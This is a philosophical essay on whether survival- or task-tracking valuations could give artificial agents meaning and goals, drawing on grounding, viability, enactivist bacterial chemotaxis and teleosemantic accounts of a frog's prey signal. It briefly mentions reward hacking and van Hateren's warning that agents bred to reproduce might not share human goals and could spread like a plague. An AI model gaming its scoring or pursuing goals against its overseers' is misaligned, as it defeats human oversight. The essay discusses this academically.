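# Can valuations that track survival or task success give artificial agents meaning and goals?

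## The proposal, the objection and the terms

An agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a bacterium, a frog, a warehouse robot or a chess program. Many agents also evaluate their situation, meaning that something inside them goes up or down as the situation improves or worsens, and what they do next depends on it. Some theorists think meaning begins with these evaluations. In their view, an agent's internal states mean something to the agent itself, and not only to an observer, because its evaluations track its prospects of survival. A variant for machines replaces survival with success at a task.

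If the proposal is right, engineers could use it to build machines with meanings and goals of their own. The obvious objection is that they have built evaluations like these for decades, under the names reward, value function and utility function. Which side is right depends on what exactly the evaluations have to do, so the terms need defining first. A *valuation* is any internal state or function by which an agent ranks or scores situations as better or worse.

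### Grounding

The psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, gave the best-known statement of the worry that a machine's states might mean nothing to the machine. A classical computer program is a symbol system, which combines arbitrary tokens by explicit rules that apply to the tokens' shapes and not to what they stand for. A person can consistently interpret the tokens as standing for horses or bank balances, but that meaning is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", as it is for the print in a book. Harnad compared the program to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more unknown signs. He was building on the Chinese Room of the philosopher John Searle, who imagined himself answering questions in Chinese by matching shapes according to rules, without understanding a word.

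*Grounding* is whatever gives a state its content without relying on an outside interpreter. The *content* of a state is what the state is about, and it determines when the state is correct or mistaken. Harnad looked for grounding in the senses. A system would tell one horse from another by using copies of the patterns that horses cast on the retina. It would use feature detectors, mostly learned, to pick out what horses share and mules lack, and the symbol "horse" would name whatever triggers those detectors. His proposal doesn't involve survival, or anything being good or bad for the system. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) adds that Harnad posed his problem only for symbolic programs, whereas Searle's argument also covered neural networks.

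Connecting a sensor may not be enough to give an agent's internal variables meaning, though. J. H. van Hateren (2015), in *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized in Artificial Agents*, objects to sensory solutions in general because a causal link between a thing and a variable does not by itself make the variable refer to the thing. For example, a puddle shrinks when the sun shines, but nobody thinks the puddle is about the sun. Something has to make it matter whether the link holds, and survival is a natural candidate.

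### Viability

The usual way of making survival precise goes back to the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who wanted a definition of staying alive that an experimenter could apply from the outside. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he noted that a man whose systolic blood pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 will soon die, and he called variables like blood pressure *essential variables*. To find them, an experimenter starts members of a species in many different states and observes what happens. A large change in hair length leaves the rest of the animal as it was, but a large change in blood pressure changes other variables too, and the deviations grow until the animal has become something very different.

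Survival then means that no essential variable leaves its limits, and behaviour is adaptive if it keeps them there. When blood glucose falls below about 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands secrete adrenaline and the liver turns its stores into glucose; when the level rises too high, the pancreas secretes more insulin. An experienced cat likewise keeps its temperature within limits by moving closer to a fire as it burns low and backing away as it flares up. Ashby described only what an organism does, leaving out what it feels or thinks, and drew no conclusion about meaning. Later theorists took the step from staying within limits to having states with content.

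McShaffrey and Beer (2026), in *Viability Space Decomposition*, put Ashby's idea in current mathematical form. Their constraints assign "true" or "false" to every state of an agent, and the "true" states make up its viability region. Some starting points in the region eventually lead to death and others never do. But a yes-or-no map cannot rank one living state above another, so a valuation needs a graded measure to track. In this graded sense, *viability* is a system's capacity to go on existing or functioning, often expressed as its probability of staying within certain limits. A *viability function* assigns a number to how well the system is persisting. *Cognition spaces* (2026) uses one that measures the system's distance from a terminal boundary, such as energy depletion or structural collapse, and takes the expected total over a period of future time.

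Distance from the viability boundary and chance of survival are different quantities. In McShaffrey and Beer's models, an agent can start at the boundary and never die, provided nothing pushes it outward, while another that starts well inside is already on a path to death. Anyone who ties meaning to viability has to choose between such measures and also choose a period. Over a long enough period, every machine's chance of survival is close to zero, so all its situations get nearly the same value.

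### Reward, value and utility

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. At each step the program receives a number, the *reward*, and training shapes it to accumulate as much reward as it can. The designer normally decides what earns reward: a point for each parcel delivered, say. A *value function* looks further ahead. For each situation it gives the total reward that the agent can expect from there on under a given way of acting:

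v(s) = expected value of (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …), starting from situation s

Here r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ is the reward at the step after that, and so on. Designers often shrink the later terms so that distant rewards count for less. An empty corridor gives no reward, but it may still have a high value if there are parcels at the end of it.

In decision theory, a *utility function* is a numerical scale of preference that covers gambles as well as certain outcomes. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the choice of whether to carry an umbrella to show why ranking the outcomes is not enough. Rain has a probability of 0.6, and the utilities are 0 for getting wet, 5 for staying dry with an umbrella to carry, and 10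 for staying dry with free hands. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the order is the same, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The right choice therefore depends on the spacing of the utilities as well as their order. Multiplying every utility by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to all of them, never changes which option is best, but other changes can.

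### The tracking condition

Write W(s) for an agent's expected viability in situation s, or for its chance of succeeding at its task, and V(s) for the agent's valuation of s. The *tracking condition* is that, for any two situations s and t:

V(s) ≠ V(t) exactly when W(s) ≠ W(t)

No single author owns this formula. It is a reconstruction of what several proposals share, and its authors-by-adoption mostly ask for less.

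The closest published theory to the survival version is van Hateren's. It starts from *fitness*, the measure by which an evolutionary process selects agents, which van Hateren takes to be the expected number of offspring per unit of time. On this theory, organisms carry an internal estimate of their own fitness, spread through the body rather than stored in one place. The estimate controls how much they vary at random. When it is low, the organism is in trouble and changes a lot, which may lead to something better. When it is high, the organism mostly stays as it is. Lineages with poor estimates die out, so the estimate in the survivors refers to their true fitness. The match only has to be good enough to be useful, whereas the tracking condition requires a perfect one. The theory also concerns reproduction, which differs from survival, since some salmon die after spawning.

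A small invented example shows how much the condition lets through. A robot can be in four situations, with these chances of still running in a month's time and three possible valuations:

| Situation | Chance of survival | Valuation A | Valuation B | Valuation C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docked | 0.99 | 10 | 99 | 1 |
| Near the dock | 0.90 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Far away, full battery | 0.90 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
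| Far away, low battery | 0.20 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

All three valuations meet the condition. Each gives the same number to the two situations with a 0.90 chance of survival and a different number to each of the others. But valuation C scores bad situations higher than good ones, so a robot that sought the highest score on C would leave its dock and run its battery down in the far corner. The condition must therefore at least require that a higher chance of survival always goes with a higher valuation.

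That rules out C but keeps both A and B, which rank some gambles differently. Suppose the robot can either stay near the dock or accept a coin toss that puts it in the dock or far away with a low battery. Its chance of survival is 0.90 if it stays and (0.99 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.595 if it accepts the toss, so staying is better. If the robot scores a gamble by the average value of its outcomes, weighted by probability, the toss scores 5.5 on valuation A, below the 7 for staying, and the robot stays. On valuation B the toss scores 49.5, far above the 3 for staying, and the robot accepts it. Valuation A also fails if the chance of landing in the dock rises to 0.8, because the gamble then scores 8.2 and beats the 7, although the survival chance is still only 0.832. To get every gamble right, a valuation has to space the situations in proportion to their survival chances, as (99, 90, 90, 20) does. Such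 a valuation is a utility function for survival, so repairing the condition until it guides action well turns it into a concept decision theory already had.

Order doesn't remove the tie in the middle either. Being near the dock and being far away with a full battery are physically different situations that may call for different actions. The condition requires both to have the same value, so a valuation of (10, 7, 6, 1), which separates them, fails. Any information the robot has about where it is must therefore be stored outside the valuation.

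The table also doesn't determine what the robot should track. If its job is to deliver a parcel to the far corner, its best situation may be far from the dock with a full battery. Valuation A, which ranks the dock highest, would then pass the survival version of the condition but fail the task version.

### A live dispute

Researchers currently disagree about who gets to pick the standard. Page (2026), in *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation*, proposes six operations that any adaptive system must perform. One of them, Valence, sorts what the system encounters into good and bad, and Page requires this valuation to rest on the system's own persistence. Most present AI systems instead get their valuations from engineers, preference data and reward models. For Page, such a machine could conform to human goals very well and still have no Valence, because nothing is at stake for it. A thermostat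 can fail to hold its set temperature and still be a working thermostat, and its owner can move the set point without harming it. Page calls the thermostat's conditions stipulated and an organism's constitutive, because an organism stops functioning if it cannot maintain them. Ashby had described a thermostat as goal-seeking, but he defined goal-seeking by behaviour alone.

Page calls the theory a working hypothesis, and there is little evidence for it in machines. Page suggests that reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting flaws in its scoring, may come from the lack of a valuation of its own, but acknowledges that engineers have established explanations for such failures. The paper reports no experiment in which adding the missing valuation fixed one. Van Hateren is much more pessimistic about building such agents, warning that those with reproduction as their own ultimate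 goal would have no reason to share human goals and would sometimes multiply like a plague. These would be compelling reasons not to build them even if it were possible.

The *relabelling objection* is that a viability-tracking valuation is only a reward, value or utility function renamed. Suppose a designer gives the robot one point if it is still running at the end of the month and nothing otherwise. Its value function is then its chance of survival, 0.99 in the dock and 0.20 in the far corner with a low battery. This function meets the tracking condition with no theory of meaning behind it. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) reports something similar in an ordinary agent trained on a game where it had to keep up its food and drink levels. Changing a ripe plant in front of the agent to an unripe one, with everything else held fixed, changed its value estimate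 by 0.652 on average, and the result met the paper's criterion in 1,870 of 1,883 states. A critic will ask what further fact could make the plant mean something to that agent.

### Four questions

A verdict on any particular agent, whether a bacterium or a language model, depends on four questions.

Part of the case against external reward concerns who sets the standard. A thermostat's owner sets its standard, but nobody seems to set a bacterium's. Van Hateren considers robots that evolve under an experimenter who lets the fastest ones reproduce, and concludes that their goals remain parasitic on human goals. Page would presumably judge the robot with its monthly point in the same way. This is the most intuitive part of the case, but it needs more argument than it usually gets. Natural selection is also a process outside the organism, and two internally identical machines could get their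 standards from different sources.

Read literally, the tracking condition allows a valuation to be perfect or meaningless, but not meaningful and mistaken. Suppose the battery gauge sticks at "full", and the robot, far away with a low battery, scores its situation 7 instead of 1. It seems natural to call this a mistake, but the condition implies that the valuation has no meaning at all, because it now gives the same number to two situations with different survival chances. A workable theory needs something that keeps the standard in place when the tracking fails. For van Hateren, evolutionary history does this: an inaccurate estimate is still about true fitness, because agents whose estimates had no connection to fitness would have lost out to the others.

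The robot's 7 might refer to the distance to the dock, the charge in the battery, or a survival chance of 0.90. Goals raise the same difficulty. An agent's *goal content* is what the agent is aiming for, as distinct from the signal that trained it. A robot that earned points for docking might be aiming for the dock or for the charge that comes with it. Van Hateren connects a single number to things in the world through the signs that go into it. An organism cannot measure its fitness directly, so it estimates it by combining many internal signs of what helps and what harms. What each sign refers to depends on its role in the estimate, and several signs may merge into a compound such as "danger". A sign that corresponds to nothing relevant refers to something false or non-existent. However, different sets of signs could produce much the same estimate, and van Hateren accepts that reference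 on this account is somewhat fuzzy.

To show convincingly that a valuation adds something to an ordinary reward or value function, a proponent would have to name something that an agent with its own valuation can do, or get wrong, and that the robot with its monthly point cannot. Van Hateren's candidate is a loop in which a low estimate makes the agent vary more. Robots that an experimenter breeds for speed have no such loop, but a programmer could add one that uses speed in place of fitness, and van Hateren has simulated a loop with an arbitrary goal. On van Hateren's account, the estimate in the speed loop would lack aboutness, because reproduction rather than speed would still decide which autonomous robots persisted. The two robots would then have the same mechanism and differ only in where the standard came from.

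## The bacterium that swims towards sugar

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards some sugars and away from some poisons. No engineer gave it that goal, so if any agent has a standard of its own, a bacterium should. Enactivists, who trace perception and thought back to the activity by which living things keep themselves alive, have made the most use of this example. *Living systems* names the biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo as their most notable exponents.

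### From metabolism to meaning

The argument starts from a feature of organisms that the philosopher Hans Jonas put at the centre of his account of life. Unlike a stone, which persists by keeping its matter, an organism persists by exchanging its matter. It takes in molecules, builds them into itself and expels others, and it dies if the exchange stops. Jonas concluded that an organism's existence is its own achievement. That achievement depends on surroundings that may not provide what the organism needs.

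In the early 1970s Varela and his fellow biologist Humberto Maturana reached a similar idea by thinking about cells. An *autopoietic*, or self-producing, system is a network of processes whose products keep regenerating the network and separate it from its surroundings. For example, a cell's metabolism produces the membrane, and the membrane holds together the molecules that metabolism needs. Enactivists call such a system *precarious* because each process would break down without the others.

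Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, brought the two lines of thought together. They were arguing against the view, common in biology since Immanuel Kant, that organisms merely look as if they had purposes. Their argument can be put in five steps:

1. A living system exists only as long as it keeps producing itself.
2. It can fail, and its surroundings affect whether it does.
3. Some encounters therefore help it to continue and others threaten it.
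4. Things around it thus have a value in relation to it that they would not have otherwise.
5. This value is what they mean to the system.

Varela's example was sucrose. The molecule can form a gradient in water and pass through a cell membrane whether or not anything is alive, but it is food only because a bacterium swims up the gradient and uses it to survive. Weber and Varela therefore distinguish an organism's environment, the physical impacts it receives, from its world, which is the same environment evaluated from the standpoint of survival. Thompson, who took up the argument in *Mind in Life* (2007), calls this evaluation sense-making.

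The first four steps are hard to dispute, but they establish little. A piece of metal is a key only in relation to some lock, and nobody concludes that the key means something to the lock. An enactivist will answer that the lock has nothing to lose. But a candle flame has something to lose. It melts the wax and draws in the air that it needs, and it goes out if either runs short. The definition of autopoiesis excludes the flame because a flame doesn't make its own boundary, but it is not obvious why making a membrane should be what gives things meaning for a system.

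Weber and Varela concede that one can describe a cell entirely from the outside, as most biochemists do. They think self-production also creates a point of view, partly because of Jonas's claim that only a living being can recognise life. On this view, people know from their own case what it is like to want to go on living, and recognise the same striving in a bacterium that swims away from a repellent. This is weak evidence, because people also see striving in cartoon triangles and a bacterium has no nervous system.

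### Why staying alive is not enough

Di Paolo found a different gap in 2005. A system either continues to produce itself or it doesn't, with no degrees in between. A bacterium in a rich patch of sugar and another in a nearly empty patch are both alive, so self-production alone can't be used to say that the first is doing better. Ashby's yes-or-no limits had the same shortcoming.

Di Paolo's remedy was *adaptivity*. An adaptive system can distinguish tendencies that carry it towards the limit of its viability from those that carry it away, and it acts on the difference before it reaches the limit. A cell can be self-producing while it tolerates a poison that eventually kills it. To be adaptive, it must also respond to the danger in time, for example by moving away as its metabolism slows down. This gives the theory a valuation in the sense defined earlier, because something in the agent has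 to vary with how well the agent is doing. The tracking condition requires this variation to match expected viability perfectly, but Di Paolo didn't.

### How a bacterium finds food

*Chemotaxis* is movement guided by chemicals. *E. coli* swims by rotating thin filaments called flagella. Rotating them counter-clockwise sends it forward in a roughly straight line, which biologists call a run. Rotating them clockwise makes it tumble and end up facing in a more or less random direction. Receptors in its membrane feed a chemical pathway that compares the present concentration of an attractant with the concentration a moment ago. The bacterium keeps running if the concentration is rising and tumbles if it isn't. Runs towards the source therefore last longer, so the bacterium drifts towards it even though it can't aim.

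Some bacteria use a simpler strategy called selective stopping. They wander at random until food is plentiful and then tumble so often that they stay put.

The enactivist argument depends heavily on what the bacterium is responding to. In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot metabolise and ignores others that it metabolises extensively. Some mutants no longer approached certain attractants but could still feed on them. Most researchers concluded that chemotaxis is independent of metabolism in the short run. On this view a bacterium approaches sugar because sugar excites its receptors, whether or not the sugar then benefits it. If that explanation were complete, the enactivists' favourite example would be an organism that steers without responding to its own condition.

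Later work found that attraction sometimes depends on metabolism. If the soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense* is prevented from metabolising one attractant, it stops being attracted to that chemical but not to others. Chemicals that resemble an attractant but provide no nourishment don't attract it. Researchers also saw *E. coli* swim towards glycerol, a food that Adler had found it ignored. Real bacteria probably use both mechanisms that depend on metabolism and mechanisms that don't.

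### A simulated cell without receptors

In *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010) asked how much metabolism could do on its own. Their simulated cell has no receptors or signalling pathway. It contains a catalyst that combines an energy source and a material source to make more of itself. The catalyst also decays, so it disappears if supplies fail for long enough. At each step, the cell's probability of tumbling is proportional to the catalyst's concentration.

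The experimenters spread 100 such cells evenly over a square area with a food source in it, and the cells gathered around the source. Hungry cells travelled far because they had little catalyst and rarely tumbled, while well-fed cells had plenty of it and tumbled on the spot.

Further experiments showed how the cells act when they respond to the state of their metabolism instead of an outside chemical. When the experimenters added a second food everywhere, at half the peak concentration of the first, the cells largely stopped gathering at the original source because they were already well fed where they were. In another run, the cells collected in two corners that held different foods. When the experimenters added a substance that blocked the use of one food, the cells left that corner, though its food was still there, and kept collecting in the other. The cells also moved away from a metabolic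 poison, although they had no sensor for it.

A cell's history also affected its behaviour. One food was useless without an ingredient found only in a strip on the far side of the area. Cells gathered at this food if they had already passed through the strip, and otherwise wandered past it. Finally, the experimenters combined two crossing food gradients with a patch of poison. Most of the 5,000 cells they tracked ended up where the mixture kept their metabolism going, rather than where either food was most concentrated.

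Egbert and colleagues conclude that whether a chemical attracts or repels a cell depends on what the cell's metabolism can do with it at the time. Such a cell can also respond appropriately to a substance that neither it nor its ancestors have met. A cell that relies on receptors can do so only if one of them happens to react to the substance in the right way.

That advantage is real and partly shows what an agent's own valuation could add, but most of it comes from the choice of variable. The catalyst level reflects the combined effects of everything that touches the cell, so behaviour that depends on it responds to all of them. An engineer could get the same advantage by making a robot respond to its battery charge instead of to particular landmarks.

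The model is a proof of concept. Egbert and colleagues chose the reaction energies by hand, partly so that the model would show the phenomena they wanted to study, and their simulated cells use no energy to move. They measured where the cells gathered, not how long the cells survived. They point to a possible counterpart in nature: fumarate, a product of ordinary metabolism, acts directly on the flagellar motor and makes tumbling more likely. When they wrote, nobody had tested whether bacteria find food this way.

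A follow-up paper, *Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Egbert, 2013), found situations in which simple behaviour that responds only to metabolism fails to prolong survival, and others in which behaviour that responds only to the environment fails. A simple switch between the two was enough to combine them effectively.

### One inner state, two fates

McShaffrey and Beer's model is precise enough to show why, in general, an agent's inner state alone can't determine how well it is doing. Their model cell needs two molecules, which help to make each other and each require a different food. The cell dies if either molecule falls below 0.1 units, and it bursts if their total exceeds 20. It lives on a line with one food concentrated at each end, and it always moves towards the food for whichever molecule is scarcer.

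A complete description of the situation therefore takes three numbers, two for the cell's chemistry and one for its position. *Viability space decomposition* divides all combinations of these numbers into regions according to whether the cell survives indefinitely, runs out of a particular molecule, or bursts. McShaffrey and Beer first simulated a million starting points at each of nine positions, then calculated the borders between regions directly. To find one type of border, they took states in which the cell just touches a limit without crossing it and goes on to survive, and traced the paths to those states backwards in time. These paths separate cells that will survive from cells that won't. The calculation revealed two thin regions that the simulations had missed, where the cell is bound to die.

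Their equations can be used to compare two cells with the same chemistry. Both contain 10 units of each molecule, which puts them at the bursting limit. The first cell is midway between the foods. It loses each molecule faster than it makes it, so it moves away from the limit and settles at about 6.4 units of each. The second cell is 10 units of distance closer to one of the foods. It makes one molecule so fast that the total rises immediately, and it bursts.

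| | Midway | 10 units towards food 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of food 1 | 10.0 | 46.6 |
| Concentration of food 2 | 10.0 | 0.2 |
| Change in total of both molecules, per unit of time | −0.25 | +0.76 |
| Outcome | survives | bursts |

A valuation that depended only on the cell's chemistry would give these two situations the same score, although the cell survives in one and dies in the other. It would therefore fail the tracking condition. To meet the condition, the cell would also need information about its location.

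The model also suggests that the condition is unnecessary for behaving well. The cell compares two molecules and moves accordingly, which is enough to keep it alive indefinitely from a whole region of starting points. It does not calculate its overall prospects, and it has no map of fates like the one the scientists drew.

### What robots lack

In 2009 the cognitive scientists Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke turned the enactivist argument into two requirements for building artificial agents. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) restates them. The first, *autonomy*, is that the designer should create conditions in which an agent produces and sustains its own identity, and would disintegrate if it stopped doing so. The second is Di Paolo's adaptivity.

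Ordinary robots can meet something like the second requirement. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock before its battery runs out. But it doesn't meet the first, because a factory made its parts and they don't need the robot's activity to last. If the battery runs out, the robot stays intact until somebody charges it. On Froese and Ziemke's account, it therefore has no existence of its own to protect. The simulated bacterium doesn't qualify either, because its catalyst is a number in a computer, which a programmer can restore after it reaches zero.

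Kiverstein and colleagues acknowledge that machines that physically produce themselves have proved difficult to design. They favour Di Paolo's 2003 proposal to build robots with self-sustaining habits instead. Such a habit is a pattern of sensing and moving that persists only if the robot keeps enacting it, so it is precarious in roughly the way a metabolism is. These robots are easier to build, but the standard becomes the survival of the habit rather than of the robot. Nail-biting, for example, sustains itself but does nothing for the biter. An agent may therefore do very well by this standard while harming itself in other ways.

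### Can the bacterium be mistaken?

Even if sugar matters to the bacterium, it doesn't follow that any state of the bacterium is about sugar. Carbon monoxide matters to a person asleep in a room with a faulty heater, but the sleeper may have no state that is about carbon monoxide. A state with content can also be mistaken.

When *E. coli* swims up a gradient of a chemical that it can't metabolise, its receptors seem to have mistaken the chemical for food. Self-maintenance explains why the trip was useless, but not why the receptors' activity meant "food" rather than "this chemical". If it meant "this chemical", there was no mistake. The usual answer appeals to what such receptors did for the bacterium's ancestors, but then the content is fixed by history rather than by the organism's present struggle to stay alive.

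A cell that steers by its metabolism has the opposite problem. A valuation has less room to be false the closer it is to the process it evaluates, and the cell's catalyst level is part of the metabolism it evaluates, so it can hardly be wrong about how that metabolism is going. It can be wrong only if it is about something further off, such as the cell's chances tomorrow. If a substance sped up the making of catalyst today and destroyed the cell a day later, the cell would stay next to it and die. This is clearly bad for the cell, but nothing in the mechanism refers to tomorrow, so it is hard to say that the cell was wrong about tomorrow.

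Enactivists can reply that they never meant content of this kind. Kiverstein and colleagues use "meaning" and "relevance" interchangeably, and say that an agent's actions can be adequate or inadequate for keeping it viable. On that view, a bacterium that chases a useless chemical has failed at something without having a false belief. This position is consistent and probably the best one available to them, but it leaves the grounding problem unsolved.

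Even the weaker claim has critics. In *Enactivism, action and normativity*, Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo (2015) object to the enactivist attempt to explain norms without social life. They draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following a rule, in which he pointed out that if whatever seems right to someone is right, there is no such thing as being right. A community can separate seeming right from being right by correcting its members, but a lone bacterium has no community. An enactivist can answer that starvation also separates them, since a bacterium that swims the wrong way starves whatever anybody thinks. Starvation does give an independent measure of harm, but it is less clear that it gives a rule, because it kills the bacterium without correcting it.

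### Must the bacterium register the difference?

*The Challenge of Normativity* (2025) proposes a further requirement, that behaviour follows a norm only if the organism is guided at the time by a capacity to discriminate differences of value and respond to them. It is not enough that an observer can tell which outcomes are good for the organism. It is hard to say what this capacity would be in a bacterium. Bacteria presumably lack it if it requires conscious awareness of value, and if it requires elaborate inner representations, the theory has assumed the kind of thing it was meant to explain.

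A purely receptor-driven bacterium seems to fail this test. It responds to concentrations of certain chemicals, which usually go along with value, and it keeps swimming when they don't. The simulated cell does better, because anything that helps or harms its metabolism changes its behaviour through the same variable. One could still object that its flagella respond to the concentration of a molecule, just as a receptor does. One way to test this objection is to change that concentration without changing the cell's condition. If a real bacterium steered by fumarate, an experimenter might make a starving cell tumble in place by raising the fumarate level near its motor. This is impossible in the simulated cell, because adding catalyst temporarily improves its metabolism.

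Enactivists reply that adaptivity already meets the demand. On their view, to discriminate value at this level is just to act differently as conditions get better or worse, and no inner observer has to notice the difference first. This seems right as far as it goes, and it requires neither consciousness nor elaborate representation. But a robot that slows down as its battery drains and heads for its dock also acts differently as conditions get worse. To deny that the robot discriminates value, enactivists have to appeal again to self-production and say that the bacterium will die if its regulation fails, whereas the robot will only stop.

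## The frog that snaps at black dots, and its sudden duplicate

A frog sits still until something small and dark moves past its eyes, then shoots out its tongue. At a pond the moving thing is usually an insect, and the frog gets a meal. If someone flicks a lead pellet past it, the frog snaps at that too. Most people would say the frog mistook the pellet for a fly.

It is surprisingly hard to explain why this is a mistake. On the simplest theory, a state is about whatever causes it. But pellets cause the frog's signal as well as flies, so the signal would be about flies or pellets, and the frog would be right to signal at a pellet. Whatever causes an apparent error becomes one more thing the state is about, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem.

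### What the signal is for

*Teleosemantic* theories try to solve the problem by appealing to function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* surveys the versions of Ruth Millikan, David Papineau, Karen Neander and Fred Dretske. Roughly, the function of a part is whatever earlier parts of its kind did that led to their selection. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive and reproduce, so hearts are for pumping. A heart that has stopped is still for pumping, which is why it counts as failing. A frog's signal can likewise have a function that it fails to perform on a particular occasion.

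This fixes a defect in the tracking condition, under which a valuation loses its meaning as soon as it goes wrong. Teleosemantics can allow for a lot of error. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive for cover. On Millikan's theory, the splash means danger, even if most splashes are false alarms, because diving helped beavers when there was danger. Likewise, a valuation could be wrong most of the time and still have content, provided that the occasions when it was right explain why the agent has it.

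Papineau starts from desires. A desire is for whatever effect led selection to favour it, and a belief is true if the action it helps to cause would satisfy the desire behind that action. For example, if someone goes to the fridge because they want food, the belief that helps to cause the action is that there is food in the fridge.

### Content from success

Papineau's account of belief, without the evolutionary history, is close to *success semantics*, which derives a state's content from the conditions under which acting on it succeeds. The idea comes from Frank Ramsey, who in 1927 discussed a chicken that avoids caterpillars of a certain kind. Avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous, so the chicken in effect believes that they are poisonous. In 1990 J. T. Whyte extended this to all beliefs by proposing that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that, when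 the belief combines with any desire to cause an action, the action will fulfil that desire.

Whyte's theory is the closest philosophical theory to the task version of the tracking condition, and Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, explains why it fails as it stands. One problem is that an action usually depends on several beliefs, so its success doesn't reveal the content of any one of them. Defenders reply that the same belief contributes to many actions in combination with different beliefs, so its content can be worked out from all those actions together, like an unknown in simultaneous equations. This helps only if the agent does many different things with the same state, and a frog does little with its signal except snap.

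Nanay sees a more serious problem in the fact that someone may be right about where the cookies are and still fail to get them because the cupboard is locked. Whyte answered that people who act also believe that nothing will get in their way. But people often act when they think they only have a chance of success, and being right about that doesn't guarantee success. If Whyte instead defines the extra belief as whatever would make success certain, the theory becomes true by definition and explains nothing. Nanay therefore keeps Ramsey's idea only for the simple states that guide action directly, which seem to include the frog's signal. These states are more likely to guide action well if they are correct.

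### Three readings of one record

The frog's signal might mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". Suppose that in one summer a frog snaps at 900 flies, 60 other edible insects and 40 drifting seeds.

| Meaning of the signal | Correct snaps | Mistaken snaps |
|---|---|---|
| Fly | 900 | 100 |
| Food | 960 | 40 |
| Small dark moving thing | 1,000 | 0 |

The frog eats 960 insects whichever meaning is right, and its weight, chance of surviving the winter and expected number of offspring are also the same. Somebody who knew the frog's viability at every moment, and exactly how the signal varied with it, still couldn't tell which row of the table was correct, even with more summers of data.

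Success semantics doesn't settle what the frog's signal means either. The signal means food if success is getting nourishment, but only a small dark moving thing if success is hitting the target.

Fodor used the frog against teleosemantics. He argued that if flies and small dark moving things always coincided in the frog's habitat, selection for detecting one would equally be selection for detecting the other. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes, which is how biologists separate the heart's pumping from its thumping even though they always occur together. This reply is good but doesn't solve the whole problem. In Neander's example, a gene alters an antelope's haemoglobin so that the animal takes up more oxygen. It can then live on higher ground, where it finds richer pasture and becomes healthier. Every step contributed to the gene's success. Similarly, the frog's detector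 responded to small dark moving things, which helped the frog catch them and so fed it. Each of these steps contributed to the detector's success, so none is a side effect like the heart's thumping.

### Attempts to choose

Millikan determines what the signal means by looking at the mechanism that uses it. The frog's prey-catching system helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so the signal means frog food. Critics ask why it doesn't also mean that there is oxygen, since the frogs needed that too in order to benefit from a fly. Millikan answers that content includes only conditions that vary with the signal. It is harder to explain why the signal doesn't also mean that the fly is uninfected or that no crow is nearby, since these occasional dangers would also have prevented the snap from helping the frog.

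Paul Pietroski invented a creature, the kimu, to show how odd the results can be. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an inner state that responds to red. These kimu enjoy seeing red, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state means something like "no snorf here" rather than "red", although a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this. Anyone who derives content from survival must also choose whether to accept such results, because what keeps an animal alive may be something it cannot recognise.

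Neander reaches the opposite conclusion about the frog. Selection can favour only responses that a system is capable of, and the frog's eye doesn't respond to nutritional value, so the signal means something small, dark and moving. It doesn't mean the light that reaches the eye, because the visual system responds to the light in order to respond to the object. On this view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no visual mistake. Frogs can still make visual mistakes, as when those with certain brain injuries try to catch an experimenter's hand or their own limbs.

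Dretske worried about bacteria whose tiny internal magnets steer them along the earth's magnetic field, down into low-oxygen mud where they thrive. A bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths. When this happens, they may be wrong about where the oxygen is, or they may be right about the local magnetic field. In 1986 Dretske proposed that a state is definitely about the more distant thing, such as oxygen, only if the creature can learn new ways of detecting it. Barry Loewer objected that a creature stops learning when it dies, so the complete list of its ways of detecting something is still finite. Dretske later dropped learning as a requirement for having content, but kept it for content that explains behaviour.

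Others have declined to choose. Nicholas Agar combined the answers into "small, dark, moving food", while Papineau and Daniel Dennett think the content of such simple states is indeterminate and that this is harmless. They may well be right about frogs. Neander's reading is more useful for explaining how frog vision works, and Millikan's for explaining why snapping keeps frogs alive. But neither Millikan nor Neander could get an answer from the survival record alone. Millikan had to add the mechanism that uses the signal, and Neander what the eye can respond to.

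### States that describe and direct

People can believe that there is food in the fridge without wanting any. The frog probably has no separate belief and desire, because one signal both registers the prey and sets off the snap. Millikan calls states like this *pushmi-pullyu representations*, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. They both describe how things are and direct what to do. A honeybee's dance, for example, describes where the nectar is and directs other bees there. The description is false if there is no nectar there, and the direction goes unfulfilled if the other bees stay in the hive.

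A state that both describes a situation and directs a response is the closest match in these theories to a valuation. For example, the state that keeps a bacterium swimming as sugar increases could mean both "conditions are improving" and "carry on". The match isn't exact, because a bee's dance directs a particular flight, while a robot that scores its situation at 7 has no reason to act until it compares that score with those of other situations. Like the frog's signal, the 7 could also describe several different things.

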